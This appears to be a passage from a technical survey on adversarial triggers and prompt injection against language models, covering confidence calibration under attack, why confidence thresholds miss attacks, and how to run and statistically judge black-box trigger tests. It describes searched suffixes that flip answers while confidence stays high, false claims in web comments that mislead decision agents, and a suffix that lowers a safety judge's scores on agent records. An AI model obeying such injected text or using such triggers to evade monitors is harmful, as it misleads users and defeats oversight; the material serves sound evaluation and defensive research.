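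Their search started from random sets of words, most of them about uncertainty, and repeatedly combined the best sets. In each round, the model had to answer every sample question with every trigger and every way of asking for confidence. With 20 triggers, 20 rounds, ten questions and four ways of asking (the first three numbers are invented), that is 16,000 answers, many of them with written reasoning.

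Obadinma and Zhu included the control that the December studies lacked, a set of random tokens. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three question-answering datasets and four ways of asking:

| Added text | Fall in average stated confidence (points) | Correct answers that change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.3 | 45.2 |
| Searched trigger | 10.3 | 55.9 |
| Searched trigger made to read naturally | 3.4 | 7.2 |

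Random tokens changed almost half of the correct answers but left the average confidence nearly the same. The search lowered confidence by another 10 points but changed only 11% more of the correct answers. The more natural triggers also lowered confidence but changed far fewer answers than random tokens did. On this model, a fall in stated confidence was evidently a poor guide to how many answers went wrong.

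Much of the damage may come from the instability of a small model that reasons in several steps. When Llama-3-8B gave its answer directly, random tokens changed 20% of correct answers and searched triggers changed 23%. GPT-3.5-turbo was much more stable. On one dataset, random tokens changed 5% to 8% of its correct answers, depending on how it gave its confidence, and searched triggers changed 4% to 11%.

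Stated confidence can also stay the same through many small edits, so a search has no signal to guide it. One of the other attacks in the study replaced words in a question with synonyms and looked for any fall in confidence. It found one for only 29% of questions on average, and for 3% when Llama-3-8B answered a set of trick questions with step-by-step reasoning.

Attacks that were not designed to change confidence had little effect on it. On SST-2 sentences that earlier attacks had altered to fool classifiers, the models' confidence was at most 5% lower than on the originals, although their accuracy also fell. A user who watched only the stated confidence would have had little reason to doubt the answers.

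### Why an attack can look normal to a user

An attacker and a user look at different numbers, even when the model returns the same output to both. The attacker knows the correct answer and follows its probability, *p*. The user doesn't know which answer is correct and sees the probability of whichever answer the model chose. With two options, this confidence is

$$c=\max(p,\,1-p)$$

Suppose a search produces these four suffixes, one after another (the numbers are invented):

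| Suffix | Probability of the correct answer | Model's answer | Confidence shown to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | right | 0.95 |
| First | 0.80 | right | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.55 | right | 0.55 |
| Third | 0.30 | wrong | 0.70 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | wrong | 0.95 |

The attacker's number falls at every step, so the attacker can tell which suffixes to keep. The user's number falls at first, but under the fourth suffix it is back to 0.95, exactly the model's confidence without an attack. The user never sees the earlier suffixes or the clean document, and so has nothing to compare the 0.95 with.

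Low confidence can expose an attack that barely succeeds. The search in FlipJev stopped once the average probability of "no" on the training documents was reliably above 0.5, so some of the flipped answers may have had low confidence. An application that rejected every answer with confidence below 0.8 might have caught many of them. But an attacker who knew about this limit could keep searching until the wrong answers passed it.

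ECE can't warn users while they are using the model either, because testers need the correct answers to calculate it. It can show after a test that a model's confidence was unreliable, but not whether a particular answer a user receives is wrong.

### False claims on a web page

Li and colleagues measured how a decision model's confidence changes when hostile text misleads it. They tested four models: two versions of Jev, Luna Decisions and Microsoft Decision-1. Each of 1,440 tasks showed a simple web page with numbers, a comment from an outside person, and two to four answer buttons. The model had to do a calculation or comparison and click the right button.

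One task gives A as 2 and B as 3 and asks whether A is greater than B. On the clean page, the comment makes no claim about the answer. In one attack, it contains the false conclusion that someone has verified that A is greater than B. In the other, it misinterprets the evidence by claiming that A stands for −2 and B for −3. Both attacks leave the task's numbers unchanged, so the correct answer stays the same.

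The researchers wrote the false claims from templates, fitting a wrong answer to each task, rather than optimising triggers through a search on any model. The results therefore show what can happen to calibration when a model accepts a readable false claim, but not whether a searched string of gibberish would leave a model equally confident.

Each cell gives accuracy, mean confidence and ECE as Li and colleagues report it, all in percent:

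| Model | Clean page | False conclusion | False reading of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8 / 93.0 / 2.2 | 36.8 / 83.4 / 47.2 | 36.6 / 76.0 / 41.1 |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5 / 95.4 / 1.7 | 80.5 / 86.5 / 6.9 | 27.2 / 79.9 / 52.8 |
| Luna Decisions | 79.0 / 76.6 / 3.4 | 33.8 / 79.4 / 45.7 | 45.0 / 54.8 / 11.8 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.6 / 90.4 / 3.3 | 43.0 / 89.3 / 46.9 | 40.4 / 79.0 / 38.6 |

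The mean expected calibration error (ECE) across the four models rose from 2.6% on clean pages to 36.7% with false conclusions and 36.1% with false evidence. Nearly all of this error was overconfidence. For Jev 1.13 with a false conclusion, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 46.6 points, almost as much as its ECE.

Good calibration on clean pages did not ensure good calibration under attack. Jev 1.14 had the lowest ECE of the four models on clean pages and the highest with false evidence. It was much harder to fool than Jev 1.13 with a false conclusion but easier with false evidence, so testing only one kind of attack would have given a misleading picture of the newer version.

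Average confidence would be hard to use as an alarm. Luna Decisions' average confidence rose slightly with false conclusions, although its accuracy fell by 45 points. Jev 1.13's average confidence fell by 10 points, but only when every page contained the attack. If one page in ten contained it, the average would fall by about one point.

Task difficulty had opposite effects on the two attacks. False conclusions worked better on hard tasks, perhaps because accepting a supplied answer is easier than calculating one. False evidence worked best on easy tasks, where the models reliably did the calculation but used the wrong numbers. From the easiest level to the hardest, Jev 1.13's ECE rose from 23% to 74% with false conclusions and fell from 68% to 20% with false evidence.

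The results on easy tasks help explain why the model gives wrong answers with such high confidence. If it processes the problem as if A is −2 and B is −3, high confidence that A is greater is justified. The confidence then seems to reflect how clearly the answer follows from the text, including the part the attacker wrote.

Among tasks that a model had got right on the clean page, the attacks lowered the probability of the correct button in 87% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the attack. This includes many cases in which the model still clicked the right button. Attackers and testers can use this drop as a signal because they have both the clean page and the right answer, but users have neither.

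### Confidence thresholds

A common safeguard is to act only on answers above some level of confidence and send the rest to a person. These are the numbers of right and wrong decisions by Jev 1.13 that would pass such a threshold:

| Threshold | Clean page | False conclusion | False evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,365 right, 75 wrong | 530 right, 910 wrong | 527 right, 913 wrong |
| 0.80 | 1,242 right, 9 wrong | 228 right, 696 wrong | 114 right, 586 wrong |
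| 0.95 | 1,089 right, 2 wrong | 20 right, 464 wrong | 33 right, 317 wrong |

On clean pages, a confidence threshold of 0.95 keeps 80% of the right decisions and only two wrong ones. On pages with a false conclusion, the same threshold rejects half of the wrong decisions but 96% of the right ones, which raises the error rate among accepted decisions from 63% to 96%. High confidence on these pages is a sign that the model's decision followed the false conclusion.

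Real traffic would mix clean and attacked pages. Suppose one page in ten contains a false conclusion. Jev 1.13 would then be wrong on 11.0% of pages without a confidence threshold, on 6.4% of those that pass a threshold of 0.80, and on 4.7% of those that pass 0.95. The threshold looks useful because it removes most ordinary mistakes, but at 0.95, about 96% of the remaining errors would come from the attack. A developer who tracked only the overall error rate could easily miss this.

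The 0.80 threshold worked better in one case. When false evidence misled Luna Decisions on tasks it had got right before, 84% of the wrong answers had a confidence below the threshold. However, its mean confidence on clean pages was only 0.766, so the threshold would also reject many ordinary answers.

### Instructions and brief reasoning

Some of these errors may reflect an unclear task. The basic instruction was to choose the action that advanced the user's task, with no guidance on how to treat the outside comment, and a comment explaining what a symbol means could be genuine in another setting. When Li and colleagues told the models to ignore all external information, Jev 1.13 chose the attacker's answer in 10% of cases instead of 62%, and its ECE fell to 3.7% with false conclusions and 2.2% with false evidence. Luna Decisions improved much less and still chose the attacker's answer in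 42% of cases.

A model can't ignore outside text if its task is to summarise a discussion or check a customer's email, so the researchers also tried an instruction to weigh external information against the original records. With this instruction, false conclusions succeeded less often on all four models, but false evidence succeeded more often on three of them. On Jev 1.13, the success rate fell from 62% to 44% for false conclusions and rose from 61% to 67% for false evidence. Telling a model to consider the comment carefully may lead it to use the comment in its calculation.

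Brief reasoning helped more. The researchers compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna on 48 of the tasks, each with both kinds of false claim. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 96 attacked pages:

| Model | Basic instruction | Instruction to weigh the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Luna Decisions | 29.2 | 38.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 54.2 | 68.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna, low effort | 83.3 | 95.8 |
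| GPT-6 Luna, high effort | 92.7 | 99.0 |

At low effort, GPT-6 Luna used an average of fewer than 30 reasoning tokens, about a sentence or two. Reasoning accounts for about half of the improvement from 38.5% to 95.8%, although Li and colleagues emphasise the full increase and attribute it to reasoning. Even with reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Luna was far more accurate than Luna Decisions, so the other half comes from some other difference between the two products.

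Most of the added delay also came from switching to the chat model rather than from reasoning. With the basic instruction, Luna Decisions took 0.16 seconds on average, while GPT-6 Luna took 1.20 seconds without reasoning and 1.84 seconds with low-effort reasoning. The comparison doesn't include an ECE for GPT-6 Luna, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors were any easier to spot.

Reasoning probably helps most when a claim and the evidence needed to reject it are on the same page. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested a harder case, in which a model had to search for the evidence. They generated thousands of linked articles about invented events, then put one false article at the top of the first search results. The true articles remained available, and the model had up to 100 rounds of searches and page visits before giving an answer and its confidence as a percentage.

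With the false article, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and the accuracy of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. Both models could reason at length, but the article still misled them. These are no longer the strongest models, and the article was a plausible text written for each question, not a fixed trigger. The questions were still answerable, since people who used the same search tool on a small sample of them were right 98% of the time without the false article and 93% with it.

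The models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy collapsed. GPT-5 also searched barely more than before, averaging 6.61 tool calls instead of 6.45. Shah and Ozgur suggest that the models may rely too heavily on whatever comes first in the list, but they didn't test this by moving the false article further down.

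## How to run and read a black-box trigger test

A tester who can reach a model only through an API can still try triggers found on other models. If accuracy falls more than it does with control texts, the model has a weakness. If it doesn't, the tester knows only that these triggers failed.

### Why a failed attack proves little

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness a "negative goal", because a robust system must withstand every attack and nobody can try them all. It therefore recommends evaluating with adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs for the particular system, and says other attacks have very limited value. A transferred trigger isn't adaptive, because it was found without using the target.

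They wrote mainly about image classifiers, but the gap is just as large for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. On Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed attack succeeded in 21.7% of cases, averaged over several defences, and the strongest adaptive attack in 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap was 11.5 points. The adaptive attacks used 40 cases selected because they were vulnerable, so they may succeed less often on ordinary cases.

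Fixed attacks still give a useful baseline, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out. If a trigger flips none of 128 answers, the 95% upper limit on its flip rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/128</sup>, or 2.3%. That limit applies only to that trigger in that prompt, on inputs like those tested. In *FlipJev*, fixed injections flipped no answers, but searches fitted to single documents flipped 58 of 180 answers on nine datasets. Most of those flips needed more than 1,000 queries, and the total was still rising when the searches stopped at 2,000.

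A failed search would be stronger evidence if the attempts covered the whole space of allowed texts closely enough. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* sets out this condition for paraphrases. A dozen suffixes out of about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> are far too few to meet it.

### Before the first query

The tester should finalize the triggers, inputs, prompts and scoring rule before sending anything to the target. If the tester edits a trigger after seeing the target's answers, the test becomes a black-box search, and the result no longer measures transfer alone.

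One trigger per seen model is too few, because the results vary so much from one search to the next. Meade and colleagues fitted three triggers to two Llama 2 chat models together, and two of the three got no harmful responses from those models. They ask researchers to state how many searches they ran.

Testers should also run each trigger through the same set-up on its own seen model. If it no longer works there, a zero on the target may just mean that the software changed a space or misplaced the trigger. Carlini and colleagues similarly advise trying new attacks first on systems known to be weak.

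The choice of seen model depends on what the tester wants to learn. Carlini and colleagues recommend using one as similar to the target as possible, or several at once, which gives the attack its best chance. Testing whether triggers transfer between families requires an unrelated model, and a failure is then even weaker evidence of how the target would fare against triggers from a more similar one.

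### Controls, wrappers and repeated queries

Every input should go to the target both with and without the trigger. It helps to alternate the two, so that an unannounced change to the model affects both about equally. The test should include inputs that the model gets wrong without a trigger. If answers vary by chance and the tester keeps only the inputs that the model first got right, it will get some of them wrong the second time, and there will be no changes from wrong to right to offset them.

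Random strings of the same length as the searched trigger, put in the same place, show how much damage any gibberish would do. Xu and colleagues found that this damage could be more than half the effect of a searched trigger. With 19 random strings, a searched trigger that was no different from them would have a one in 20 chance of doing the most damage. When the target's tokenizer is secret, the tester can match the length both in characters and in the tokens of a public tokenizer.

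Adding neutral sentences instead of the trigger tests whether ordinary extra text is enough to change the model's score. *FlipJev* used this control when Jev judged whether records of an AI agent's actions were safe. The universal suffix lowered the safety score by more than 0.05 on all 30 held-out records in each of two datasets, while neutral text of equal length did so on at most two of the 30.

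The test should also vary the wrapper, meaning the instructions and formatting around the input. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested ten small instruction-tuned models with no attack. On SST-2, accuracy differed between the best and worst of four prompts by 50 points for Mistral-7B and by 8.4 points for the smaller Phi-4-mini. The test should therefore measure a trigger's effect as the difference between attacked and clean accuracy in the same wrapper. Running 128 inputs in four wrappers gives 512 pairs of answers, but they come from only 128 independent inputs.

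If answers to the same query vary, the tester can repeat each query an odd number of times and take the majority answer, using the same number of repeats for clean and attacked inputs. *FlipJev* accepted a flip only if at least two of three further queries confirmed it. Of the 58 flips from its searches on single documents, 50 also appeared in at least six of ten fresh queries. The tester can also send the clean inputs again in a separate batch to measure how many answers change without any trigger.

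Suppose the tester runs each of 128 inputs clean and with each of three triggers, 19 random strings and two neutral sentences. Running every version three times in each of four wrappers takes 38,400 queries. *FlipJev* reports about two minutes and ten cents for 2,000 queries on an email, so a similar test on Jev would take about 40 minutes and cost about two dollars. A chat model that writes long answers would cost far more.

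### Is a drop of 4.7 points real?

Suppose a model answers 128 questions, first without a trigger and then with one (the numbers are invented):

| | Right with trigger | Wrong with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Right without trigger | 90 | 10 |
| Wrong without trigger | 4 | 24 |

The number of correct answers falls from 100 to 94, which is a loss of 4.7 points. McNemar's test asks whether the changes lean clearly in one direction. It ignores the 114 answers that stayed right or stayed wrong. If the trigger had no overall effect on accuracy, each of the other 14 would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided test gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as ten to four:

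$$p = 2\sum_{k=10}^{14}\binom{14}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{14} = \frac{2942}{16384} \approx 0.18$$

Chance alone would produce such a split 18% of the time, so this drop is weak evidence of an effect. It doesn't show that there is no effect either, because an approximate 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 10.4 points to a gain of 1.0 point.

The result depends on the number of flips in each direction as well as on the difference between them. All three of these tests lose six correct answers overall:

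| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Exact *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 26 | 20 | 0.46 |

A study that gives only the change in accuracy leaves readers unable to tell these cases apart.

To settle a drop of this size, the tester needs more inputs. Let *q* be the share of answers that change between right and wrong (14/128 = 0.109) and *d* the drop in accuracy (6/128 = 0.047). To have an 80% chance of a result below *p* = 0.05, the tester needs about

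$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q}+0.84\sqrt{q-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2} \approx 390$$

inputs. The exact test is slightly stricter and needs about 420, a few more than the 408 pairs in MRPC's validation set. With 128 inputs, the test would detect a real drop of this size only about a quarter of the time. Doubling the sample to 256 looks sufficient at first, because 20 flips against 8 would give *p* = 0.036. But the counts vary from sample to sample, so the chance of success is only slightly better than even.

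Trying several triggers makes a false alarm more likely. Nine independent tests of harmless triggers would have a 37% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The tester can correct for this by dividing the threshold by the number of triggers. For nine triggers, this lowers the threshold to 0.0056 and raises the required number of inputs to about 650. Alternatively, the tester can use half of the inputs to find the most damaging trigger and test only that trigger on the other half.

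### What to report besides accuracy

The distribution of predicted labels can show that a model has switched from always predicting one label to always predicting the other, as Phi-1.5 seems to have done on MRPC. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, is 50% before and after such a switch, however unbalanced the test set is.

If the interface returns probabilities, the report should include the margin, which shows whether correct answers came close to flipping. The average margin can hide large changes on a few inputs, so it also helps to report the share of inputs whose margin fell by at least half.

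ECE belongs in a separate column because it measures something else, and it needs a precise definition. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed it from the raw probability of the chosen label, then again after rescaling the label probabilities to add up to one. The two versions differed by an average of 0.149. For Mistral-7B on SST-2 in one prompt format, ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with rescaled ones. A trigger that moves probability from the labels to unrelated words can change the raw version a lot without changing the rescaled one.

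ECE is also noisy in small tests. With 128 answers spread evenly over ten groups, each group has about 13. Even if a model's confidence were exactly right, the gap between confidence and accuracy in a group with a confidence of 0.8 would average about 9 points by chance.

If the model states its confidence in words, the tester should count how many replies contain a usable number. With one prompt wording, only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's SST-2 replies did. An ECE based on those replies would describe almost none of the model's answers.

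### Why raw nats do not compare across families

CalLogP, CalCE and the margin are all in nats, but a drop of one nat on Qwen2 isn't equivalent to one on TinyLlama. Suppose two models always choose the same answers, but the second has raw scores twice as large, so its probabilities are more extreme. A suffix reduces the first model's margin from 1.0 to 0.4 and the second's from 2.0 to 0.8. The drop in nats is twice as large on the second model, yet both have moved 60% of the way to a flip.

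Scores based on the correct label alone are also hard to compare between models, because a log-probability can't rise above zero. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 without a trigger, its score can rise by at most 0.11, while the score of a model that gives it 0.02 because it usually starts its reply with another word can rise by up to 3.9. Such differences may come from the chat template and have nothing to do with how well the model understands the input.

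Tokenizers add to the difficulty, because one may keep "positive" whole while another splits it in two. Summing the log-probabilities of all the tokens gives the log-probability of the complete spelling on both models, but scoring only the first token, or averaging per token, would measure different things on each. The null prompt doesn't solve this, because its term cancels out of the change in CalLogP.

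Raw values in nats are best used only to compare triggers on one model in one wrapper. Across families, the tester can compare changes in accuracy and balanced accuracy, the rates of flips in each direction, and each margin's change relative to its clean value.

### Label scores and written answers

A label score may not match what the model would write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, asked six instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions. They compared the option with the highest first-token probability with the option in the written reply, as identified by a trained classifier. These are some of their results on MMLU, in percent:

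| Model | Questions where the two choices differ | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of first-token choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

*Look at the Text* (2024) also reports generally higher MMLU accuracy for written answers. Answers can still differ when accuracies are similar. Mistral's two accuracies are less than a point apart, but the choices differ on 15% of questions.

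In one test, Wang and colleagues added an example of the answer format to survey questions, and the answer in the example happened to be "C". Llama2-70B-Chat's first-token choice was then "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. A trigger could likewise make the same label score highest on nearly every question while the written replies remain more varied. The December studies judged answers by label scores, so the constant labels they seem to have produced might not appear in free text.

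Newer models may follow format instructions better than these older ones, but the scoring problem remains. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small models to reason before answering science questions, average accuracy appeared to fall from 79.6% to 14.2%. Their scorer checked only the first character of the reply, which was often the start of a word such as "Let". Searching the same replies for the final answer raised measured accuracy to 75.5%. Xu and Wang's test of GPT-3.5 has a similar risk because it accepted a label only among the first five tokens.

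*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes a second way to misread a first token. An "A" may be the first word of a sentence rather than the model's choice of option A. Prefilling avoids some of these errors by starting the model's reply with a fixed phrase that leads into the answer. The answer prefix in the December studies has a similar purpose.

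A tester can check the label scores by letting the model write its answers freely on a sample of the inputs, with and without the trigger. If the written answers and label scores disagree more often with the trigger, the change in label scores doesn't reliably show what users would see. Removing the answer options makes the test harder. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that frontier models score considerably lower, and rank differently, when they have to produce an answer themselves.

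### Success rates from different studies

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and measure it accurately. In their example, two jailbreak methods had reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first rate counted a request as successful if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the second used a single response. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

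Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak. They drew 50 responses to each request at a high temperature, which makes responses more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had a reported rate of 88%, though with a slightly different judge.

A trigger's measured effect also depends on the metric. In the invented test above, the trigger lowers accuracy by 4.7 points, but its success rate is 10% if success means flipping a correct answer. Soor and colleagues report net accuracy, Xu and colleagues count the best of three triggers, and *FlipJev* counts flips among confident correct answers, so their figures can't be compared directly.

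Even with the same definition, errors in judging the replies can make equally vulnerable models look different. If an attack truly succeeds with probability α, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on two systems and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%. This happens if TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on one system and 90% and 30% on the other. A tester who uses a judge to read free-text answers should therefore check its errors separately for each model, and for clean and attacked replies, since a trigger may make replies harder to read.
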